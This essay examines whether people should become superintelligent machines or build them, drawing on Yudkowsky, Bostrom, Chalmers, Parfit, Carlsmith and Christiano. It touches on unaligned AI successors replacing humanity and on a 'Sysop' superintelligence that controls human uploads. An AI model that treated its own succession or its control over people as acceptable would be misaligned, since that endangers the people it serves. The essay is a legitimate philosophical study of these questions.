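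Den Otter imagined an uploaded mind in which AIs would handle practical matters and answer fully to a small human part at the centre. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could safely build such an AI could also build one that protected humanity, because whether an AI works doesn't depend on whom it answers to. He was right that both need the same reliability. But an AI that serves one person can ask that person what to do, while one that protects humanity has to decide between billions of people who want incompatible things.

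The symmetry fails at the second premise, because preserving motives is a different task from supplying them. An upload would start with a person's affections and scruples, including many that nobody has managed to write down. The makers of a new machine have to put the values in, and if human values are fragile, as Yudkowsky later argued, even a small omission could ruin the result. Today's AI systems learn a great deal about what people value from human writing, which narrows the gap, but a system could learn what people value without being motivated by it.

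But human motives are not always good for other people. In March 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that a person whose self survived the change would surely not kill off their fellow humans. Den Otter's views give reason to doubt this. In 2000 he said he would not be much surprised if "might makes right" proved to be an eternal truth. In an earlier message, which Yudkowsky (1999) quoted with disbelief, he had proposed testing uploading on animals and then on humans, preferably ones who did not grasp its full potential. If a person like that became superintelligent with the same motives, the rest of humanity might be worse off than with a well-made superintelligent machine.

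Good motives in the first uploads would not determine what later ones wanted. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that fast, cheap copying might again make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values. Uploads willing to make many copies of themselves would soon outnumber those who were not, even if no upload changed its mind.

Yudkowsky's beliefs about motives have changed a great deal since 1999, when he thought it quite possible that no human motives would survive. He wrote that emotions were adaptations to life as hunter-gatherers and "fundamentally disposable" to any superintelligence. Only logic seemed non-arbitrary to him. He thought that if the universe had an objective purpose, a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover it and act on it. On that view, it hardly matters whether a mind starts as a human or as a program, because every mind that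 becomes intelligent enough will either find the same purpose or discard its old motives.

By December 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) was calling his earlier belief in "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake. In a later essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he explained that in 1997 he had thought of "should" as a kind of force that would bind any mind able to work out what it should do. He had also argued that the risk of being wrong could be ignored, because if life had no meaning, building a superintelligence was no worse than anything else, and if it had a meaning, people needed a superintelligence to find it.

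Another of his essays, *Could Anything Be Right?*, identifies the gap in this reasoning. A superintelligence would need some procedure for discovering morality, and he had never asked where it would get one if nobody had written it into the starting state. In a later debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he argued that intelligence can serve any compact goal and that AIs are not automatically nice, and Caplan agreed with the second claim.

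This change of mind removes much of the support for his 1999 conclusion. If intelligent minds don't all arrive at the same purpose, what they want at the start matters enormously, and starting as a person is the surest way we know to start with human wants. Yudkowsky's argument still works against anyone who thinks becoming superintelligent avoids the problem of keeping goals stable, because an upload that rewrites its own mind faces that problem too and may be less well designed to cope with it.

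### Medicine without an upper limit

Yudkowsky gave a different reason in 2007 for thinking that transhumanism raises no special moral question. He argued that transhumanism is a simplified humanism. We should pull an unconscious six-year-old girl off a railway line, and cure a man of 45 of a disease that will ruin the rest of his life, because life and health are good. It would be odd if that reason stopped applying at some age, so we should also save a woman of 95, and restore a man of 120 to full vigour if we ever learn how.

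He treated intelligence in the same way. A boy of nine with an IQ of 120 has a brain disease that will gradually reduce it to 110, and everyone agrees that doctors should stop it. If his sister's IQ is 110 and a safe treatment could raise it to 120, it is hard to see why she should not have it. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test relies on much the same thought. Applied to becoming superintelligent, the argument has these steps:

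1. Life, health and intelligence are good for the people who have them.
2. There is no age or level of ability at which they stop being good.
3. Becoming superintelligent would be a long series of gains in these goods.
4. So it raises no moral question that ordinary medicine does not.

Yudkowsky defended the second premise partly by its simplicity, since a rule with no upper limit needs no special cases. Simplicity is a weak guide here. "Warmer is better" is simpler than a rule with an upper limit, and it is good advice for someone freezing, but anyone who followed it without limit would die. His challenge to opponents to say where the limit falls and why is stronger. For length of life, it is difficult to name an age at which a healthy person who wants to go on living should die. For intelligence, Agar at least offered a reason for a limit, which is that increasing a capacity can eventually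 take away what made it worth using.

The third premise assumes that the person who gets the last improvement is still the one who got the first. The old worry about turning Bloggs into Haydn is that Bloggs might not survive the change. An increase in IQ from 110 to 120 is too small to raise this worry, but multiplying someone's intelligence a millionfold might. The girl on the railway line would then be a poor guide, because the point of moving her is that she survives.

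Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that becoming a superintelligent machine is an ordinary matter, not that building one is. Caring about the lives of existing people is a reason to heal and strengthen them. It is a reason to create new minds only if those minds would help people who already exist, and it is a strong reason not to create minds that would kill those people. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's simplified humanism should therefore see a large difference between becoming a superintelligent machine and building one that replaces everyone.

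The philosopher Andy Clark offers another way to see becoming machines as ordinary. He calls humans "natural-born cyborgs" because they have always built tools into their thinking. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* retells his and Chalmers's famous example, in which Inga and Otto both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, whose memory is impaired, looks up the address in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applied the idea to AI, writing that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems".

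If a notebook can be part of Otto's mind, an AI that he consults all day might be too. De Garis's Cyborgs would then be doing on a larger scale what people have done since the invention of writing. The distinction between becoming machines and building them would also be less clear, since a person could build a machine that later became part of them.

But differences of degree can add up to a difference in kind. A small lump of enriched uranium stays slightly warm as pieces are added, until one more sets off a chain reaction. Whether AI tools have a similar threshold depends on what made the notebook part of Otto.

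Clark's own account suggests one candidate. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes a passage in which the organism "remains the core and currently the most active element" of human thinking, even when the thinking extends beyond it. Otto meets this condition easily, because the notebook does nothing until he opens it. A person joined to one of de Garis's devices would not meet it for long. The article then considers the opposite arrangement, in which a machine is at the centre and uses people as resources. Such a system might look just like an extended human from outside, even though the person in it would have the role that the notebook has for Otto.

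Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think that present AI already needs a category of its own. They use the word "midtended" for cases such as writing with a program that keeps proposing the next sentence, where the result is neither wholly intended by the writer nor simply the work of the writer's extended mind. Unlike Otto's notebook, which returns only what he put into it, an AI can produce ideas that its user never had and might not have chosen.

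A rough test of whether the machine is a separate agent is what it would do if the human part died. Otto's notebook would do nothing. If the machine half of a Cyborg would carry on with its own projects, it was already a separate agent, however fast its connection to the brain. The test is harder to apply to someone whose brain has changed gradually, because there may be no separate machine half. Clark's examples are all tools that people pick up and put down, so they are more relevant to merging with a machine than to becoming one.

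### Build first, choose later

Someone who thinks the choice between becoming and building is important might still think that nobody needs to make it yet. This is close to the plan that Torres attributes to most of the transhumanist movement, and it rests on three premises:

1. People can build a safe superintelligence before they know how to become superintelligent.
2. That superintelligence would be able and willing to transform anyone who asked.
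3. Nobody loses anything important by waiting.
4. So for now people need only decide how to build it safely.

Yudkowsky defended early versions of this claim in his exchanges with den Otter. In July 1999 he argued that if the first uploads turned out to be charitable, it would be much safer to belong to the second wave, since the first would be more like "suicide volunteers". *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000) proposed that a machine go first instead. This machine, the Sysop, would offer den Otter the chance to upload and improve himself. Yudkowsky thought people might realistically create an AI with these instructions before 2015, but that uploading a thousand people at once by then was out of the question. Neither happened, but his guess about which would come first still looks reasonable.

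Den Otter (1999) wanted the opposite order, and wrote that a rational person would do almost anything to delay superintelligence until he could "transcend himself". He did not believe that a machine's good behaviour in its first few hours was much evidence of how it would behave over the billions of years to come. The Sysop's offer also came with conditions. To stop an improved den Otter from harming anyone, the Sysop would have to remain more intelligent than he was. It would also need either stronger defences than his or control of every channel through which he could affect the outside world.

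Yudkowsky expected living under the Sysop to feel no more confining than being the Sysop, except to someone who wanted to hurt others. Den Otter called it a "partial prison" that he would carry in his head. He would rather rule a smaller territory, at a safe distance from any potential enemy.

How much a person loses by waiting depends on why they want to become superintelligent. Someone who wants a longer life or new kinds of experience could get nearly all of that from a benevolent Sysop, and might get it sooner, because the machine would do the research. Someone who wants to be the equal of the most powerful minds, as Chalmers recommends, could never become one if the Sysop were built first, because it would help people reach only levels below its own.

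If people became superintelligent first, they would set the terms for everyone else in the same way. Hanson expected uploads to multiply, wages to fall and total wealth to rise. An unaltered person who lived on a salary might then have to upload to earn a living, and so could not decide at leisure. He thought society as a whole would still do better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than to delay or segregate them.

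Den Otter also did not count the people who would die during the wait that his order requires. About sixty million people die every year. If a safe superintelligence would have cured them, then holding it back until he was ready to change would deny other people the life he was trying to secure for himself. If the machine is not safe, holding it back would protect them instead, so the argument for waiting depends heavily on its first premise.

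Making a superintelligence "safe", as that premise requires, already involves making part of the choice. Its builders cannot consult it about its instructions before it exists. They could tell it to let people work out the difficult questions for themselves, but it would still need some idea of who counts as a person and what counts as harming one. Suppose a dying woman asks the machine for a scan that would destroy her brain, and asks it to run the copy. If the machine has orders to protect human life, it must treat her request as either a rescue or a killing. Its builders could tell it to do whatever she asks, but then they would have decided for everyone that a person may become a machine.

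## The claim that it is the central question about values

Telling a machine how to answer the dying woman requires a view on what people may become. Some people conclude that humanity should settle this question before any other about its future, because the answer determines what counts as success, survival or loss. Two people could agree on every fact about the year 2200, including how many minds there are and how each of them feels, and still disagree about whether it is a triumph or the end of humanity.

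### What counts as extinction

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) built their research agenda around preventing human extinction rather than global catastrophe, partly because the meaning of extinction seems clearer. Moravec imagined people replacing themselves with digital emulations of their own minds, and Hanson imagined an economy in which emulations, modified and selected for useful work, do most of the jobs. But Critch and Krueger had to set aside the question of whether humanity would be extinct if such emulations kept running after the last biological human died.

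There are at least three possible answers:

- On a biological answer, humanity lasts only as long as the species *Homo sapiens*.
- On a personal answer, it lasts as long as there are humans, or minds that continue particular humans, as uploads might.
- On a successor answer, it lasts as long as something that humans brought into being carries on intelligent life.

Imagine that nearly everyone chooses to upload over the next century, and the few who refuse die of old age without children. On the biological answer, humanity is then as extinct as if an asteroid had killed everyone. On the personal answer, the change is more like a mass emigration, provided that people survive uploading. On the successor answer, humanity has survived, but it would have survived just as well if a plague had killed everyone and left their machines running.

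The choice between becoming machines and only building them is a choice between survival and extinction only under the personal answer. The biological answer counts both worlds as extinction, and the successor answer counts neither as extinction.

A definition can't settle which world is better, though. Someone who thinks the uploaders' world contains no humans could still prefer it to the plague, because nobody in it died against their will. Critch and Krueger noted that humanity could go extinct willingly, and that readers may sometimes need to take "extinction" to mean involuntary extinction. They also suspected that the answer to the puzzle would make little difference to most current safety work. If they are right, the question is less central today than its advocates think, since people who disagree about emulations can still cooperate to stop AI from making the Earth uninhabitable.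 The disagreement becomes urgent when somebody can offer uploading, or has to tell a powerful machine what to preserve.

*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005) defines an existential risk as one that would either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition doesn't mention humans, and one of these losses can occur without the other. A million years of contented human life could count as a catastrophe if the best kinds of life lie beyond human reach and people never get there.

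Later in the essay he imagined someone instantly and painlessly killing all six billion people then alive and replacing them with six billion very similar new ones. Intelligent life would lose none of its potential, but he thought we should strongly resist the exchange because "human beings are not disposable". For the same reason, he wanted as many existing people as possible to have the chance to become posthuman, instead of being replaced by new posthumans.

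The two measures are consistent, since a terrible wrong need not be an existential catastrophe. But they support different conclusions about how quickly to proceed. Any delay means more people die without the chance to become posthuman, which Bostrom considered a reason to move quickly, other things being equal. He also called global security the one requirement transhumanists could not compromise on. Someone who cares mainly about existing people might accept a somewhat greater risk to the distant future to save them.

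### Goods that nobody wants yet

If the best lives are beyond human reach, it is not obvious how they could be good for humans. Bostrom borrowed an answer from the philosopher David Lewis, who thought that what is valuable for a person depends on that person's dispositions. On his theory, something is a value for someone exactly when that person would want to want it if they knew it perfectly and thought about it as clearly as possible. "Want to want" excludes mere cravings, since a smoker who wants a cigarette may wish that she didn't.

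Bostrom argued that some posthuman goods may be values for us now, even though no human has ever wanted them. Similarly, someone who has eaten only porridge may already be disposed to love curry. A transhumanist can therefore aim to help humans realise their own ideals, some of which human biology may make impossible, without favouring posthumans over humans.

The comparison with curry depends on the eater's dispositions staying the same. Tasting the curry gives her new information, and those dispositions determine whether she favours it. But acquaintance with a posthuman good might require a new brain, which could bring new dispositions. For almost anything, an engineer could presumably build a brain that would want to want it once acquainted with it. The theory therefore helps only if we can separate changes that let people perceive a good from changes that make them favour it. A better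 memory seems mostly to help people perceive a good, but a new emotion may do both.

It is also unclear who "we" are. Two people might want to want different things even under ideal conditions, so a posthuman life could be a value for a mathematician but not for her brother. Bostrom could accept this, since he wanted people to choose for themselves and expected some to stay as they are. The harder case is someone who becomes posthuman and may not be the same person afterwards. Bostrom compared this to Christian souls losing many of their bodily attributes before they enter heaven, which makes sceptics doubt that the purified souls are the same people.

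He replied that strict identity is not everything, and that we might be satisfied if only some parts of ourselves survived and flourished. We may not know which parts we would give up until we understand the options better, so he recommended exploring in small steps. But the explorers may change their minds along the way about what is worth keeping. Someone who removed her capacity for jealousy might find that close attachments mattered less to her, and then see no reason to stop there.

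Yuval Noah Harari ended his history of humankind, *Sapiens*, by arguing that because people might soon be able to engineer their desires, the real question is "What do we want to want?" rather than what we want to become. A smoker who wants to quit can answer it because her wish to quit stays fixed while she works on the craving. Someone who could rewrite both the wish and the craving would need some further reason to prefer one combination to another.

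### How much an heir must share

People who don't trust themselves to revise their values could try to pass on the ones they have. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that their heirs would need to inherit those values in great detail. He imagined a mind with almost every human value but lacking boredom, the dislike of repetition. It might care about love, beauty and discovery as much as anyone, but it would find the best possible experience and replay it forever, everywhere it could reach.

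Yudkowsky gave two more examples. In one, a mind wants the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has. In the other, a machine makes real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, because its makers left out the value of conscious experience. He admitted he didn't know whether such a machine was possible.

Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence might repeat itself forever, because boredom isn't a part of intelligence. An agent with almost any goal has reason to try new things while they might turn out better than the old ones. After that, most possible agents would repeat the best thing they had found. Humans want novelty for its own sake only because evolution happened to make them that way.

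He also answered people who think it narrow-minded to insist that the future reflect human values. He had no objection to a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not share, and thought the future would look like this if things went right. But preferring the strange and wonderful to the dull is itself a human value, and a mind that lacked it would have no reason to create such a galaxy.

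His examples remove an entire value, which is a very specific way of differing slightly from us. The general argument for fragility is about what happens when someone pursues a goal to its limit. In the essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2024) explained that two value systems can agree in ordinary life and still diverge sharply once their owners can rearrange everything. Carlsmith borrowed Scott Alexander's comparison with the trains around San Francisco. From Balboa Park to West Oakland it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes, but after that one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Likewise, someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who wants only to minimise suffering would both pay for a hospital. With unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss, while the second would be content to leave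 it empty.

This argument applies to humans as well as machines. Carlsmith has friends who see nothing wrong with endlessly repeating the best experience, or with living in a simulation of it, and Yudkowsky's argument seems to imply that they would be as bad a choice of heir as an unaligned AI. It also applies to one's own later self, since reading a book or falling in love can change a person's values slightly. Anyone who took the fragility of value to the limit would trust only their present self with power. Carlsmith does not hold this view, and thinks a great many humans would do far better with the universe than a machine that filled it with paperclips.

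The argument is a problem for people who hope to protect human values by becoming superintelligent. Becoming superintelligent would change a person much more than reading a book does. If tiny differences in values ruin everything, that person's values would probably change too much. If moderate differences are harmless, a machine with roughly human values might do just as well. Becoming superintelligent is safer only if the changes to a person's values would be smaller or less damaging than the mistakes engineers would make in building a machine. That may be true, because the person starts with the full set of values and might notice some losses along the way, but someone would have to show it.

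The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs we should be happy to see inherit the universe. He wanted a fallback in case alignment failed, whereas Faggella treats a worthy successor as a goal. Christiano counted an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes his observation that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thought these people were picturing the AIs as children, and that it would be just as accurate to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. He also warned against confusing whether an AI's experiences matter morally with whether it would do good things with the universe.

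Christiano's most plausible example of a good successor came from a deliberately far-fetched thought experiment, in which programmers simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then give it control of the real world. Its members would not share all our tastes, but he doubted that these differences matter much. He asked, for example, whether their lives would be worth less if their planet were 10% smaller. He also appealed to the golden rule, since we would want powerful aliens to treat us decently if our positions were reversed.

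He guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it. He was very uncertain, and added that more thought could move the estimate to zero or above 90%. He still preferred an aligned AI, because it would let people keep thinking before they did anything irreversible.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is less pessimistic about what AIs would want by default. Its author suspects that many people expect unaligned AIs to create little of value because they picture a paperclip maximiser, or assume that an AI will have alien or random preferences unless people make extraordinary efforts to prevent it. The Twitter poll cited is weak evidence of what people picture, but the assumption about alien or random preferences does need defending. An AI that learned its preferences from human culture would not have random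 ones, though it might still want things of little value, as companies can.

Carlsmith would rather not make everything depend on how similar an heir's values are to ours. Humans have long lived with people who want different things. If a neighbour plays unpleasant music in his own backyard, we leave him alone, although we would stop him from torturing someone there. Where each party has its own resources and respects the others' boundaries, no one's values need to be exactly right. Carlsmith pointed out in another essay in the series that tolerance is also one of the values we might want to pass on.

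In the same lecture, Carlsmith worries that people who try to make all future minds want the same things they do may tyrannize those minds, treating them as no one should treat a human. He thinks rational debate is an acceptable way to shape someone's values, but brainwashing is not. Tolerance also has limits, which the series illustrates by opening with Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who tried to live gently among grizzly bears until one ate him.

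### Choosing with values that will change

People who plan to become superintelligent have to judge a life that they will live themselves. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks the usual way of making such a judgement fails. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), she imagines Dracula making someone a one-time offer to become a vampire. The person has met Dracula's followers, who all adore their new lives. A trusted friend who is already a vampire admits that drinking blood sounded disgusting at first, but is sure the person will be very happy. The friend also explains that only a vampire can understand the value of being one.

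Becoming a vampire would be what Paul calls a transformative experience, as having a first child often is. Such an experience is epistemically transformative because it teaches a person something they could not learn any other way, just as someone who has never seen colour cannot learn from a description what light blue looks like. It is also personally transformative because it changes the person's core preferences.

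People normally make big decisions by imagining the life each option would bring and choosing the one they prefer. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire can't imagine that life or know what they would care about while living it. The vampires' enthusiasm doesn't help much, because the bite may have altered their desires. Agar made the same complaint about the body snatchers. In a shorter version on Oxford University Press's blog, Paul concluded that nobody can rationally choose or refuse to become a vampire on this basis.

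Her own solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, a review of her book, explained that the choice can be rational for someone who values finding out what the new life is like, whether or not it is good. This fits de Garis's Cyborgs, who want to find out what having godlike intelligence is like. But the motive is risky, because it gives them as much reason to choose a miserable new experience as a wonderful one.

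Bykvist found her answer surprising, because it seems a person could rationally refuse on other grounds. A person can object to feeding on people even if they don't know how it feels. Likewise, someone could refuse to become superintelligent because it would endanger their neighbours, or accept because the alternative was death. Paul's argument applies to people whose decision depends on what the new life would be like. It applies much less to people who only want to build a superintelligent machine, because they can keep their own preferences and judge the machine by what it does.

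The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks that decision theory can handle these choices after two changes. Under the usual theory, people should multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add the products for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew first treats people's ignorance of their own future reactions like any other ignorance. If 70% of converts rate the new life at 10 and the other 30% rate it at −20, while staying the same is worth 0, the expected value of converting is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. This is slightly better than staying the same, so a person with no better evidence should convert.

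Paul objected that a decision based on statistics about other people would not be authentic. Pettigrew answered that the person deciding uses the statistics to learn about herself, and would ignore them if the people surveyed were nothing like her.

His other repair deals with preferences that change. He gave a weight to the person's values at each time of her life and added up the results:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

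Here U is the overall value of an outcome, each u is the value the person places on it at one time, and each w is the weight given to her values at that time. For example, a woman rates staying human at 5, and always will if she stays human. She now rates becoming posthuman at −5, but would rate it at 10 after changing. If the weights add up to 1 and her present values receive weight w, staying scores 5 and changing scores −5w + 10(1 − w). She should change only if w is less than a third.

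The answer therefore depends on the weights. If each year counts equally and she would have fifty years with her present values and ten thousand with her posthuman ones, w is about 0.005, and she should change. Counting years equally would favor any transformation that reliably produced long, contented lives, whatever it made people contented with. If the weights shrink as values diverge, her posthuman self might count for almost nothing, and she should never become anything very different.

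Pettigrew saw the attraction of both approaches and left the choice of weights open. A left-wing voter might reasonably refuse to give much weight to the right-wing views she may hold one day. But a person who never adopts a child only because she doesn't yet have a parent's values seems to have made a mistake. He didn't think that the values we want to have could settle the weights, because what we want to value would probably change too. Someone who now values friends above family, and approves of doing so, might value family above friends after adopting a child, and approve of that instead.

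In a later book, summarised in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew suggested that a person facing such a choice should act as a collective of selves with different values. He wrote the book after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. Would-be parents can consult millions of people who have already made that choice, and their future selves will still be human, but nobody can survey posthumans. It is also hard to say what would make a posthuman's rating of 10 comparable with a human's rating of 5. A person could use Pettigrew's method to combine these ratings, but it gives her no way to find them when the choice is whether to become superintelligent.

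### Whether greater minds would find the answer

These problems would be easier if some things were worth wanting regardless of what anyone thought of them. Moral realists believe that there are moral truths that don't depend on our attitudes. If they are right, greater minds might discover these truths, as they might discover new mathematics. Bostrom suggested that philosophers may have failed to settle many of their oldest questions because human brains are not good enough. If so, people who refuse to create or become greater minds may never learn these moral truths.

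Realism about values is a reason to want greater minds, but not necessarily to become one. A machine could make the discoveries and explain them, unless people need posthuman capacities to understand the explanation. A realist must also accept that greater minds might discover an unwelcome truth, such as that humanity ought to make room for something better. Someone who would reject that conclusion whatever the evidence is not relying on the greater minds' judgement.

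A mind that discovered a moral truth might still not act on it. Chalmers raised this issue in 2010 by contrasting Immanuel Kant, who thought that a fully rational being would be moral, with David Hume, who thought that reason alone does not determine what a being wants. Carlsmith sides with something like Hume's view. We expect advanced aliens to agree with us about mathematics, but getting much better at chess does not lead a chess program to help the meek. Carlsmith's main claim is that the values of intelligent agents do not converge as they get smarter, which could be true even if some form of moral realism is correct.

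Many philosophers instead think that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. On that view, people who change their attitudes may also change the standard for judging the result. That standard could come from posthumans' attitudes or from our current ones. If it comes from posthumans' attitudes, the easiest way to secure a good future is to make its inhabitants like whatever they get. Engineers could make everyone adore paperclips and then fill the galaxy with paperclips. Hardly anyone would call that a success, which suggests that we judge the future by the attitudes we have now.

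But if our present attitudes set the standard for what is good, changing ourselves would not change what is good, only whether anyone still cares about it. A person who becomes superintelligent would then be in much the same position as someone who builds a superintelligent machine to succeed them, and would need to ask how much of their present outlook will survive.

Judging by present attitudes does not require preserving them forever. Most people want to learn, and are glad to have outgrown some of what they believed at fifteen. They would accept a change of values that came from argument or wider experience, but not one caused by a drug or a programmer. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky also allowed for such changes, but insisted that any criterion for telling improvement from mere change must come from the values people already have.

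Someone unsure whether moral realism is true has a reason to change slowly. If there are moral truths that greater minds would find and follow, going slowly delays their discovery, and many people who might have lived will die in the meantime. But if there are none, a hasty change could leave nobody able to recognise it as a mistake.

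## Whether the person would survive the change

Becoming a superintelligent machine differs from building one only if the person survives the change. If the process kills them, they have only built a successor that remembers their childhood. Chalmers asks separately whether the resulting mind would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Both questions matter because a mind could be conscious without being you. An identical twin is conscious and may resemble you in every respect, but if you die, your twin's survival doesn't keep you alive.

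### Three operations

The first kind of uploading to become possible may be one that destroys the brain. Technicians would freeze the brain, cut it into thin slices, record the neurons and connections in each slice, and load the results into a computer that simulates how the neurons behave. Another kind of scan would record the same detail while leaving the brain working, but Chalmers saw no technology on the horizon that could do it.

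In *Mind Children*, Moravec described a slower operation, gradual replacement. The patient stays awake, since the brain itself feels no pain. A robot surgeon opens the skull, measures a thin layer of surface tissue and writes a program that predicts how the layer responds to signals. Then it gives the patient a button. While the patient holds the button down, the program takes over from the tissue. If the patient notices any difference, the surgeon adjusts the program. When the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the idle tissue and starts on the layer below. Eventually the skull is empty, although the patient has never lost their train of thought. The surgeon then disconnects the old body, which dies, and connects the program to a new one.

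The button is less reassuring than it seems, because if the program sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals the tissue would have sent, the patient will say that nothing has changed even if their experience has changed.

### What a person is

Whether anyone survives these operations depends on what has to continue for a person to continue. Philosophers have four main answers:

- **Psychological continuity:** a person lasts as long as a chain of memories, intentions and character traits links each stage of their life to the next. This view descends from John Locke.
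- **The living animal:** a person is a human organism, and lasts as long as that organism stays alive, whatever happens to its mind.
- **The physical brain:** a person lasts as long as enough of the brain that does their thinking survives.
- **No deep fact:** once we know everything about the bodies, brains and experiences involved, there is nothing further to discover about who is who.

| View | Scan that destroys the brain | Scan that leaves it intact | Gradual replacement |
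|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | You survive, if the upload is conscious | Two beings continue you, so the view needs a rule for ties | You survive, if the upload is conscious |
| Living animal | You die | You stay in your body | You die with your body |
| Physical brain | You die | You stay in your brain | You die, perhaps by degrees |
| No deep fact | The upload has your psychology, and there is nothing more to ask | Both have your psychology | The same as for the destructive scan |

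If a person is a living animal, whether you would survive gradual replacement depends on what happens to your body at the end of Moravec's story. If the surgeon left the chips in your skull and your body stayed alive, a defender of this view could say that you had survived, like someone with an artificial heart valve. But you might no longer be conscious, and few people would think the operation worthwhile in that case.

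### One per cent at a time

Chalmers argues that a person would survive the gradual replacement of their brain, using the example of a man called Dave. Each month, surgeons replace another 1% of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did, until no tissue is left after a hundred months.

1. Each month, Dave is the same person as he was the month before.
2. If he is the same person from each month to the next, he is the same person at the end as at the beginning.
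3. So the Dave with a silicon brain is the original Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, because if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to say that Dave died in some particular month. Chalmers answers that the surgeons could replace that month's 1% one neuron at a time. The critic would then have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person, even though neurons die in everybody's head all the time.

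A critic may reply that a similar argument would prove that one grain of sand is a heap, since taking away a grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Dave may survive a little less each month. Chalmers responds that, if so, the everyday replacement of matter in our brains might be gradually killing us too. But a living brain replaces old molecules with new ones of the same kind in the same cells, and a neuron's DNA can last a lifetime. Someone who thinks we are our brains can therefore accept that we survive this everyday replacement and still object to replacing neurons with silicon.

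Chalmers makes a further argument for the case in which Dave stays awake throughout:

1. Replacing a few neurons does not break the stream of consciousness from one moment to the next.
2. If the stream is unbroken from each moment to the next, it is unbroken throughout.
3. If it is unbroken throughout, there is a single stream.
4. If there is a single stream, the original person survives.

People survive dreamless sleep, which interrupts the stream of consciousness, so survival doesn't require an unbroken stream. Chalmers claims only that an unbroken stream is enough for survival. The first premise is the most doubtful, because it assumes that silicon can sustain consciousness at all.

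In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a range of operations on himself. In the mildest, surgeons replace a few of his cells with cells modelled on Greta Garbo's. In the most drastic, they replace everything, and the person who wakes up has Garbo's looks, memories and character. Each operation differs only slightly from the next, yet Parfit plainly would not survive the last one. Dave has a stronger claim to survive because his memories and character stay the same throughout. If he survives, it is because his mind keeps its organisation, not merely because the steps are small. But anyone who wants to become superintelligent intends to change that organisation.

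If Dave can survive a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive one that takes hours or minutes. In the limiting case, surgeons replace the whole brain at once, and Chalmers uses this case to argue that people could also survive a destructive scan. He thinks the best reply is that the half-converted brains matter because they pass identity from one stage to the next. Similarly, most people say that a ship remains the same ship if shipwrights replace its planks one by one, but that a replica built from scratch in another yard is a new ship.

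Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but would hesitate before undergoing a destructive scan. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends a similar position on the basis of "immanent causation", in which a thing's earlier states directly produce its own later states. This continues in a half-converted brain, whereas a scanned brain's states reach the upload only through a file. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the two methods are equivalent for identity. They mean this as a defence of scanning, but a pessimist who accepts the equivalence could conclude that both methods kill.

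### Two Daves

If a scan leaves Dave's brain intact, two conscious beings will remember having been Dave. Chalmers calls them BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave would expect to keep Dave's possessions and friends, presumably because he is Dave. This suggests an argument against surviving a destructive scan:

1. When the scan leaves the brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain.
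3. So Dave does not survive a destructive scan as DigiDave.

The second premise is attractive because the computer has the same data and runs the same program in both cases. Some philosophers reject it because they think a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely, which is BioDave if he exists and DigiDave otherwise. On this theory, an orderly who forgot to destroy the brain would stop the upload from being Dave without touching the computer. It seems odd that my survival could depend on what happens to somebody else in another room.

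One could also reject the first premise and say that DigiDave is Dave even when BioDave exists. BioDave has at least as good a claim, so both would be Dave, and therefore the same person. But one could be asleep while the other was awake. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading can work only if a mind is an abstract object, which can have many instances, as a novel has many copies. He points out that this conflicts with the leading theories of personal identity, which treat a mind as a particular thing. The abstract view would also offer limited comfort. Burning one copy of *Emma* doesn't harm the novel, but each copy of Dave could feel pain and fear death.

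Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply, which comes from Parfit, is to treat the scan as fission, in which one person divides into two.

### Whether identity matters

Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body. Both patients wake up with his memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be identical to him, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. Yet if only one half had survived, he would have said that he had lived through the operation. Parfit concluded that dividing is not nearly as bad as dying, even though nobody afterwards is identical to him. In his view, it matters more that someone has the right psychological links to him, such as memories and intentions.

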